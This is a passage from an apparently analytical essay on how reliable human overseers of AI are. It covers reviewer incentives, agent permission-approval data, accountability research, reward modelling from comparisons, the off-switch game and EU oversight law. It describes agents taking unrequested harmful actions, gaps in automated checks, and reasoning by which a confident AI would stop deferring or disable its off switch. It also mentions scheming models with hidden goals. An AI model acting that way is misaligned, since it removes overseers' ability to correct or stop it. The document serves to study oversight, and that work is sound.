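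Both results also depend on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $625 for each error that got through, the reviewer would have just as much reason to check, and the fines would average only about 13 cents per answer. Blame and the threat of dismissal work a little like fines, but the punishment has to grow as errors become rarer, and dismissal can't take more from a reviewer than the job.

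The model leaves out pride in careful work and concern for the people an error would hurt, so it probably exaggerates how quickly conscientious people would stop checking. There is some evidence for the basic tendency. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI made a confident prediction. That can be sensible if the AI's confidence is justified, and they recommend automating those cases and giving people the uncertain ones.

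In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon similarly stresses the value of knowing when to let the AI take a task and when to step in. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 answers, and a reviewer can tell that all of them will be among a particular 100. The error rate in that group is one in 10, so the reviewer needs $6.25 per correct answer on those 100, instead of the $625 per correct answer needed on all 10,000 when the errors could be anywhere.

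### Planting errors for people to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If one answer in 50 is a planted error, the reviewer in the example needs a bonus of $31.25 per catch, which costs the employer an average of 50 cents per answer. That amount stays the same however good the AI becomes. Reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the AI made in the past.

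Planted errors might also weaken the prevalence effect, because they make errors more common. In the model, people miss errors because they decide not to look hard, but the radiologists in the hospital study were presumably trying to find cancer. If they missed it partly because they had come to expect healthy patients, more frequent test cases could help even without a bonus.

The evidence that this works in practice is limited. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the model assumes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having each case screened twice. The bursts of common targets that helped in Wolfe's experiments also led to more false alarms, which are already the reviewer's main problem in the 10,000-action example.

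### How people supervise AI agents at work

The best figures on everyday oversight of AI agents come from companies that make the agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate can't show that on its own. In the 10,000-action example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of actions. The 97% figure would be worrying if many requests were dangerous, but Anthropic thinks most were for safe, routine commands.

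Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. People may look harder at plans because a plan settles many later steps, so more depends on their answer. But a plan in plain English is also easier to judge than a line of code, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Approval rates for risky or irreversible commands in ordinary use would be more direct evidence, but neither of Anthropic's two posts about its automated check gives them.

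Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

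Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, particularly when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. So they may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. Watching the work as a whole could be a better use of attention than approving every step, but an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action. Anthropic notes that the shift may also have happened because Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default, and some people just changed the settings to what they had wanted all along.

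To measure actual harm, Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It used an AI model to judge how serious any harmful action was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

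This comparison is based on real work, but it doesn't show that the automated check caused the difference. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises. The sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product.

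### Marking the actions worth checking

An automated check could also help people by flagging actions for them to review. When Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the AI had gone further than the user wanted.

If those rates held in the 10,000-action example, the check would flag about 40 good actions and 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. About one in 11 of the flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 2,000 of all the actions. A person who reviewed only the flagged actions would know that each decision might matter, and would have time to investigate it.

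Suppose this person has a *d′* of 2 and sets the threshold halfway, like the reviewer in the bottom row of the table. Together, the check and the reviewer would miss about 1.5 dangerous actions and block about 6 good ones. The total cost would be about $15,100, compared with $23,800 for the reviewer alone. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the good actions the check flags are likely to look dangerous to a person too.

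When the check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the AI usually looks for a safer way to continue instead of asking the user. The user has to approve actions manually only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Asking a person about every flagged action would make more use of their judgement, but they would still never see the dangerous actions that the check let through, which is nearly one of the five in the example. Those would go ahead however carefully the person examined the rest.

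## What turns extra effort into fewer errors

An automated check can flag the actions that deserve a reviewer's attention, but extra attention reduces errors only if it adds something new, such as a better method or a fresh look at the evidence.

Some remedies aim only at making people try harder. For example, an employer can promise a $100 bonus at the start and deduct $10 for each mistake, instead of adding up rewards for good work. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (2022) pooled earlier studies of such schemes. The threat of a loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but by only 0.02 in the field. The laboratory figure is probably too high, because there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A new laboratory experiment, designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier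 ones, found an effect of 0.12. Yechiam gives 0.12 as the effect in field studies, but that number appears to come from this laboratory experiment.

Changing what people are paid for may work better than changing how an employer describes the pay. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which redesigned incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved the decisions that people and AI made together.

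### Having to explain a decision

Organisations often respond to mistakes by making somebody answer for them. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a decision accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when accountability improves judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes things worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. It helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and don't feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

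These conditions make sense. A reviewer whose manager hates delays can satisfy the manager by approving things, but one who will have to explain the decision to a stranger, who might object to either answer, has to think about both. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

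Researchers also distinguish between judging people on how they reach a decision (process accountability) and on whether it turns out right (outcome accountability). Telling people to be right doesn't show them how. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that laboratory studies mostly favour judging the process. For example, it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and made their probability estimates more realistic.

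But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. Most of the experiments hid what the evaluators considered a good process, so participants had to think broadly. Employees usually know which procedure their managers approve of, and can follow it even when it is inadequate.

In the largest experiment on the question, judging people on their accuracy worked better than judging them on their reasoning. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both.

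Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives the right one a 75% chance scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast and the probability a forecaster would have to give the right answer every time to get that score.

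| What people were judged on | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |

In a separate comparison, people who answered to nobody scored 0.411, equivalent to 55%, while people judged on accuracy scored 0.282. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups weren't well matched. The group that answered to nobody also got no feedback, which could explain much of the gap.

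Differences in feedback may also partly explain the main result. People judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. Those judged on their reasoning learned how events turned out, but didn't see their detailed accuracy scores until the end. Judging the reasoning did, however, lead people to write explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

Judging reviewers by results works less well when they oversee a reliable AI system, because even one who approves everything may look excellent for months. Blaming them for the rare disaster may only make them more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Three analysts can be equally good at recognising a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons but set different thresholds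 for raising the alarm, depending on which mistake they think their superiors will punish.

Telling people that they are accountable may also have little effect on those who already take the job seriously. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling commercial pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to how well they handled faulty automated advice in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

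### Practice with prompt feedback

Chang and colleagues' forecasters could learn from about 30 results over the ten months. As Thaler pointed out, people rarely get that much practice at their most important decisions. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. They will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days, and if they approve it, they may never find out that it was dangerous. If one request in 50 is a test case, they get two a day and can learn the right answer to each immediately.

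Practice and feedback are among the best-supported remedies. Twenty minutes of practice was enough for Macera's students to do better when pay was high, and Shaw and Nave's participants became much better at telling right advice from wrong when they received feedback along with a bonus. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes two studies with more realistic tasks, cervical cancer screening and baggage screening. In both, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at telling targets from non-targets, whereas in Wolfe's earlier experiment they had only changed how readily people reported a target. The effects wear off within a few dozen cases, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts.

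Teaching people about the specific mistake they are likely to make can also help. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid wasn't.

Students who had learned only that they could check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Those told they must check followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and what errors this causes. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. This training didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

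### Taking longer and looking again

Asking people to think again often does little. In Skitka's experiment, half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and the reminder made no difference. Slowing people down didn't help in Wolfe's experiments, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that making people confirm their answers doesn't help in difficult searches. Showing people where they have already looked doesn't seem to help either. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes six experiments with essentially no benefit. The one apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers ran a nearly identical experiment.

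A fresh look at the same case may be more useful than a longer look. In *Errors in visual search*, people looked for a letter T among Ls in 300 displays, each shown twice, with the repeats mixed in among the other displays. Someone who misses 10% of targets each time should miss 1% of them twice if the misses are random (0.1 × 0.1), or 10% if they always miss the same targets.

The researchers could therefore estimate the share of targets that a person would never find, *d*, from the miss rates on the first and second looks, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and the share missed both times, *P*₁₂:

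*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂)

For example, if someone misses 10% of targets on each look and 5% on both, *d* is about 4.7%, so nearly half of the misses on each look are targets the person would never find. In the experiment, *d* was close to zero, so almost all misses were random and a second look would have caught most of them. Short breaks, which seemed to restore umpires' accuracy, might also reduce random misses.

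But the letters were clear, and everyone knows what a T looks like. A reviewer who misunderstands what a command does will probably misunderstand it again an hour later, so somebody else has to catch that kind of error.

### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have the same blind spots, they both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed. Between these extremes, the share they both miss is 4% + *r* × 16%, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, they both miss 12%.

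The second reviewer will also block some good actions that the first would have approved. If each wrongly blocks 10% of good actions and these errors are independent too, together they block 19%. But *d′* still rises from about 2.1 for one reviewer to 2.6 for the pair, so the pair tells good actions from bad ones better than either person alone. Shared errors limit this improvement. If 5% of dangerous actions look harmless to everybody, adding reviewers can't reduce the misses below 5%.

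Experiments with pairs have produced mixed results. In Wolfe's baggage searches, two people together missed as many targets as the better of them did alone, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory version of breast screening in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. It also cites a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for different kinds of target, so it may help to give two reviewers different jobs.

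Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in how many of the six wrong instructions they followed. The average across both groups was 3.25, or 54%. If the members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped an error, the pairs should have followed only about 29% (0.54 × 0.54). The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and so may not have checked much.

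People may also try less hard when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Reviewers who don't see each other's answers, and are each accountable for their own, should have less reason to leave the work to somebody else.

Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 finished programs on a million test cases. All were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed.

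Yet on some test cases, eight programs failed at once. Even if each program had failed independently on 1% of cases, the chance of eight or more failing on the same case anywhere in the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000. Knight and Leveson suspected beforehand that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in how programmers work wouldn't do much to prevent shared failures. These were errors in writing programs rather than reviewing them, but a reviewer can easily overlook the same awkward case as the programmer.

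### An AI system as the other reviewer

An AI system might make a better partner than another person if its mistakes differ from the ones people make. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project led by Rishub Jain. They gave the same questions to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and detecting deception.

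The AI got 68.9% of the questions right. One person got 43.5% right on average, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, because questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, the majority would have been right on about half of the questions the AI got wrong, or 15.5% of all questions.

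Always choosing correctly between the two answers would therefore have raised the score to about 78%, but nobody knew in advance which answer to choose on each question. Xu and colleagues used people's answers when the AI was unsure and people were relatively confident. The best version of this approach got 69.3% right, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was right.

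People did have something to add on those questions. In one set, they caught attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI caught technical threats. The participants weren't experts, so specialists might contribute more. But a more capable AI would probably leave fewer errors for anyone to catch.

Xu and colleagues also gave people AI help on the questions where the AI was least confident. People who saw its two most likely answers, with explanations, got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. The help mostly led people to adopt good answers rather than catch bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong.

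*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar when it compared ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. Following the advice more often raised their accuracy only because the advice was usually right.

Another way to help people was to split a question into parts and give them the parts the AI was least confident about. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts but failed when people had to detect deception. In that case, the parts covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, and none covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

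### Pointing out the important moment

AI can also help by showing people where to concentrate and leaving the decision to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

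Players who were told the best move did best on that move, but they made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. Players who were told only that the moment was important slowed down, improved less on that move, and also played better afterwards. For expert players, the warning alone provided more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Weaker players gained less from the warning, which is consistent with extra thought helping mainly people who know what to look for.

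A likely reason for the later mistakes is that a strong move often depends on a plan, and a player who didn't find the move may not see the plan. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues make the same point about AI advice in general in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The best move for a perfect player can be a bad recommendation for someone who can't follow it up.

The chess warnings are among the most encouraging results for overseers, because people made better decisions after being told that the stakes were high. But a chess computer can identify critical moments very reliably, and warnings are less useful when some of them are missing. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid responded correctly to 89% of events overall, compared with 84% for students without one. Yet when the aid failed to announce six events, the students using it missed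 an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

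## Alignment methods that assume more reliable overseers

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many of its methods rely on people to judge what the systems do, so how well they work depends on how often those people are wrong. Some methods only need overseers to make a real effort and be right more often than not, but others work only if errors become extremely rare when a mistake would do the most harm.

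### Learning what people want from comparisons

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach to teach AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The AI then learned by trial and error to behave in ways that scored highly, while people continued to compare new clips.

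The reward model turns scores into predictions with the logit rule:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two clips, and the precision β is 1. Setting β to 1 does no harm in itself, because the reward model can scale its scores to fit people's answers. The important assumption is that β is the same for every comparison. The reward model learns to score one clip much higher than the other if people nearly always prefer it, and to score the two about equally if people's answers are divided.

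These conclusions are correct only if people are more reliable about differences that matter more. Suppose people compare pairs of computer programs. In some pairs, one program has a hidden security flaw. A fifth of raters spot it and the rest guess, so 60% prefer the safe program. In other pairs, one program is untidily laid out, and 90% prefer the tidy one. The logit rule gives a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the flaw and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for the untidiness. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly but scores untidiness as more than five times as bad as the security flaw, so an AI trained on these scores would accept the flaw to keep its code tidy.

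Raters who compare two answers usually have no more at stake personally when the difference between them matters more. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on a typical comparison, so they could respond reliably only to differences that were easy to see. Paying raters to look harder might help them catch flaws that a careful reader would notice, but not flaws that only a security expert would recognise.

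Christiano and colleagues thought human raters had a constant chance of making an error, even when one clip was far better than the other. They therefore assumed in their reward model that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%.

This allowance for lapses reduces how much a rater's slip changes the reward model. Suppose a rater accidentally picks a clip that is worse by 10 units. Under the plain logit rule, that should happen about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the model's scores would have to change considerably to fit the choice. With the allowance, it should happen about once in 20, and the scores can stay much as they are. Christiano and colleagues tested their method with several other parts removed, but they didn't test it without this allowance, so their results don't show how much it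 helped. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, also includes simulated raters who give the wrong answer a fixed share of the time, and others who pay most attention to the end of a clip.

Defenders of the method can reply that it only needs rankings to be right on average. Christiano and colleagues' results support this for simple tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Human answers were mostly 50% to 100% as useful as error-free answers from a computer, so random mistakes made more comparisons necessary but didn't ruin the result. The method failed on one Atari game, Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

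Averaging people's judgments works only when their errors differ. If 101 people judge a pair independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

### When the assumed precision is wrong

Overestimating how precise people are does more harm than underestimating it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people who guided an AI through a grid by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or telling the AI when to stop. They compared an AI that assumed a β of 1 with one that first estimated β from tasks whose goal it already knew. Estimating β helped most when people's guidance was poor, and it still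 helped when their errors were systematic.

Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option that is really worse by 3 units. An AI that assumes a β of 1 gives this mistake a probability of about 5%, while one that assumes a β of 3 gives it a probability of about one in 8,000 and will more readily conclude that the person wanted the worse option. If the person makes no mistakes, a low estimate of β does little damage, because the true goal still explains their choices at least as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate when the true value is uncertain.

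That advice matters when stakes are high because people improve far less as stakes rise than the logit rule predicts, as Dean and Neligh's ball task showed. An AI that extended the rule from everyday choices to serious ones could trust what people told it far too much. Re-estimating β for serious choices would require serious choices with known answers, which are hard to find.

No single value of β can correct an error that most raters share. Horter, Markham and colleagues showed this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), using questions that tempt people into known errors, such as anchoring. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a typical biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a language model on these labels. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly before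 training, and about 2% afterward with every fixed β they tried, from 0.1 to 1.

Changing β for all the labels changes how strongly they count, but the wrong labels still outnumber the right ones three to one. To reverse the result, the reward model has to give each right label more than three times the weight of each wrong one. Horter and colleagues came closer to this by asking another AI model how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and lowering β where bias seemed likely. The trained model then answered 68% of the questions correctly.

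The labels were simulated, and most comparisons of chatbot answers probably don't mislead three-quarters of the people who make them, but some questions do. Most students in Nairobi got the abstract base-rate problems wrong even when offered the large bonus, so paying raters more would not have produced a correct majority on those problems.

Horter and colleagues' remedy depends on how well the AI judge recognises each kind of bias. The trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points on the kinds the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on four kinds where the judge did little better than chance. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that it could be paternalistic to let an AI decide which of people's stated preferences are mistakes.

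It is unclear whether telling an AI judge that more is at stake makes it more accurate. People save effort because it is tiring, and try harder when the stakes are higher, but an AI model doesn't obviously have the same reason to hold back. A sentence saying that lives depend on the answer might make a model reason for longer or become more cautious, but it adds no evidence about the case. A fair test would give a model the same cases with and without that sentence, and count both the bad answers it accepts and the good ones it rejects. Without such a test, designers have little reason to rely on the sentence to improve accuracy. Horter and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model and what it is looking for matter more. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking picked out the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on one set of questions, while a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, managed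 82% on another set.

Learning from comparisons requires raters to be right more often than wrong and to notice serious faults at least as reliably as trivial ones, but it doesn't require their errors to fall steeply as the stakes rise. If the faults are visible to someone who looks, raters can meet both requirements by trying harder.

### The off-switch game

People may need to stop an AI system, however it learns its goals. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let them. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

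Suppose first that the person always decides correctly. They allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative, so the robot expects to do at least as well by waiting as by acting at once. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it expects to do better by waiting. A robot that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from the person's decision, so it has no such reason to keep its off switch working.

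Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then model the person's mistakes with the logit rule. They describe a person who occasionally chooses wrongly in "unimportant" situations. When the action would do a great deal of good or harm, the person almost always chooses correctly.

A simpler example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a good action would bring a benefit of 10 and a bad one would do harm of 50. The robot puts the chance that its action is bad at *p*, and the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whichever kind it is. Waiting is then better than acting at once if:

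*e* < 50*p* / (50*p* + 10(1 − *p*))

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad | Waiting is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

The more confident a robot is, the more reliable its overseer must be for the robot to have a reason to defer. Multiplying both the benefit and the harm by 100 doesn't change how reliable the overseer must be. But under the logit rule, it makes the person's errors practically disappear, so even a very confident robot should defer. If people instead make errors 1% of the time regardless of the stakes, the robot in the bottom row should always act at once.

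The result is less worrying if only the possible harm grows. If a bad action would do harm of 1,000 instead of 50, the limit in the bottom row rises to about 9%, and the robot should wait for a person who errs 1% of the time. So the robot's reason to defer depends on a steep fall in errors mainly when the robot is already confident and both the possible benefit and the possible harm are large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer to people. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI system could reason the same way about an adult it considers a poor judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes two risks that designers would have to balance. A robot that is too sure of what a person wants, and knows the person to be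 irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes inefficient.

Defenders of the approach can point out that its main idea doesn't depend on the logit rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more general result requires that people be less likely, on average, to stop better actions, and that this tendency be strong enough to outweigh the robot's confidence. An overseer with ordinary human faults could meet that condition for many decisions. Designers could also make the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

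The robot also acts on its beliefs about people, which may be wrong. If it believes that people hardly ever make serious mistakes, it will let them stop it even when they are about to choose badly, which would at least keep them in control. But an AI that studied records of people's decisions could learn how often they lapse, and by the same argument, it would then have less reason to defer. The game also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

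### Sending serious decisions to a person

An organisation can require a machine to wait for approval, so that it doesn't have to rely on the machine's own reasons for deferring. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article allows an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work if the law treats the double check as disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it, but nobody has to approve each decision.

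The EU's 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 but delayed its application until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

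Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires stronger oversight measures where the risks are greater. It doesn't assume that people automatically decide better when more is at stake, and a company could meet the requirement by giving reviewers more time, better tools or a second opinion. But it directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the system's makers have met the Act's other requirements, and those may well be the hardest to see.

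The law also relies on overseers being aware of their tendency to trust a system too much. This awareness helps only somewhat. In Skitka's flying experiment, students who had learned about the tendency still followed many of the wrong instructions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to tell when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. A company can easily document that its reviewers took a course, but to find out whether they catch mistakes, it would have to test them on cases with known answers.

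Many organisations could go further than Article 14 and require approval before any action that is costly or hard to reverse. This would help because reviewers would know that each decision matters and would have fewer decisions to make. Chess players did better after just a warning that a moment was critical. If careful reading makes a mistaken command easy to recognise, and the reviewer has time for it, extra effort may be enough for the rule to work.

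The rule requires a much lower error rate if the reviewer is the last safeguard against irreversible harm. If a serious bad action does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the reviewer's error rate on serious actions would have to be 1,000 times lower to keep the expected loss the same. None of the experiments with higher pay produced an improvement close to that.

Defenders can reply that the person is rarely the only safeguard, and that a stop button is useful even if nobody foresaw the problem, because someone watching the system may only need to notice that something has gone wrong. This is a good reply when harm builds up slowly, as when a hiring system starts rejecting suitable applicants, but a poor one when a single action deletes the records and their backups.

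### Mistakes that people can correct later

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano divides the alignment problem largely by whether people can correct mistakes afterwards. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. If an AI behaves badly in such a situation, people can collect examples, retrain it and improve its later decisions before anything irreversible happens. Christiano treats "handling catastrophes" as a separate part of the problem.

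The post also gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision could cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned AI, to be no more than about:

ρ*k*√*T*

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on the total cost after 10,000 decisions is $100,000, or $10 per decision, which is no better than getting every decision wrong. After a million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision, and the average keeps falling as the AI makes more decisions. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, the limit doesn't help, because there may be no later decisions to improve.

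This argument needs overseers to recognise bad results, but not to be more accurate at higher stakes. Christiano derives the limit by first assuming that people can measure exactly how good each decision was, but acknowledges that they can't. The usual mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, although Christiano expects them to behave similarly. Overseers' random mistakes should mostly average out over many decisions, but retraining on a mistake they all make would teach the AI to repeat it. Christiano warns that things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

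A later commenter on the post thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. That is more plausible for work whose results people can check, such as fixing a program that crashes, than for work with hidden faults.

Dividing decisions this way suggests letting an AI make the low-stakes ones and refer the rest to a person, but the AI then has to recognise which decisions are serious. In an online discussion of Christiano's wider approach, a critic argued that this would be very hard because the AI would have to learn from examples what its user considers important and apply that to unfamiliar cases, which might require it to see the world much as the user does. The critic added that people often misjudge which actions will have a large impact.

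Christiano disagreed with several steps of this argument. He would count an AI's failure to see the moral importance of a decision as an error of competence, because the AI may do harm but hasn't tried to escape its user's control. This distinction is useful because a user who is still in control can correct the AI and prevent the next mistake, but it helps less with a decision that nobody can undo.

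Referral can fail because the AI doesn't ask or because the reviewer gives the wrong answer. If the AI refers 99% of dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 16% of those, about 17% of the dangerous actions go ahead, nearly all because of the reviewer's mistakes. If the AI instead fails to refer 17%, the share that Anthropic's automated check missed in its test, and the reviewer misses only 1% of the rest, about 18% go ahead. A more careful reviewer would hardly lower that figure, because nearly all of those actions never reached the reviewer.

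### Judging whether an AI system is safe

Whether to release a powerful AI system could be one of the most serious decisions people ever make, and they may soon base it largely on research done by AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading plan for doing this. AI agents would study how to align the next generation of AI, and people and agents would combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, developers would deploy the system, which would then help to assess its successor.

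Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that this could go disastrously wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Many of the necessary judgements have no clear test of success. For example, researchers may have to decide whether good behaviour in an experiment predicts good behaviour once a system has real power. They can't safely test this by giving the system that power.

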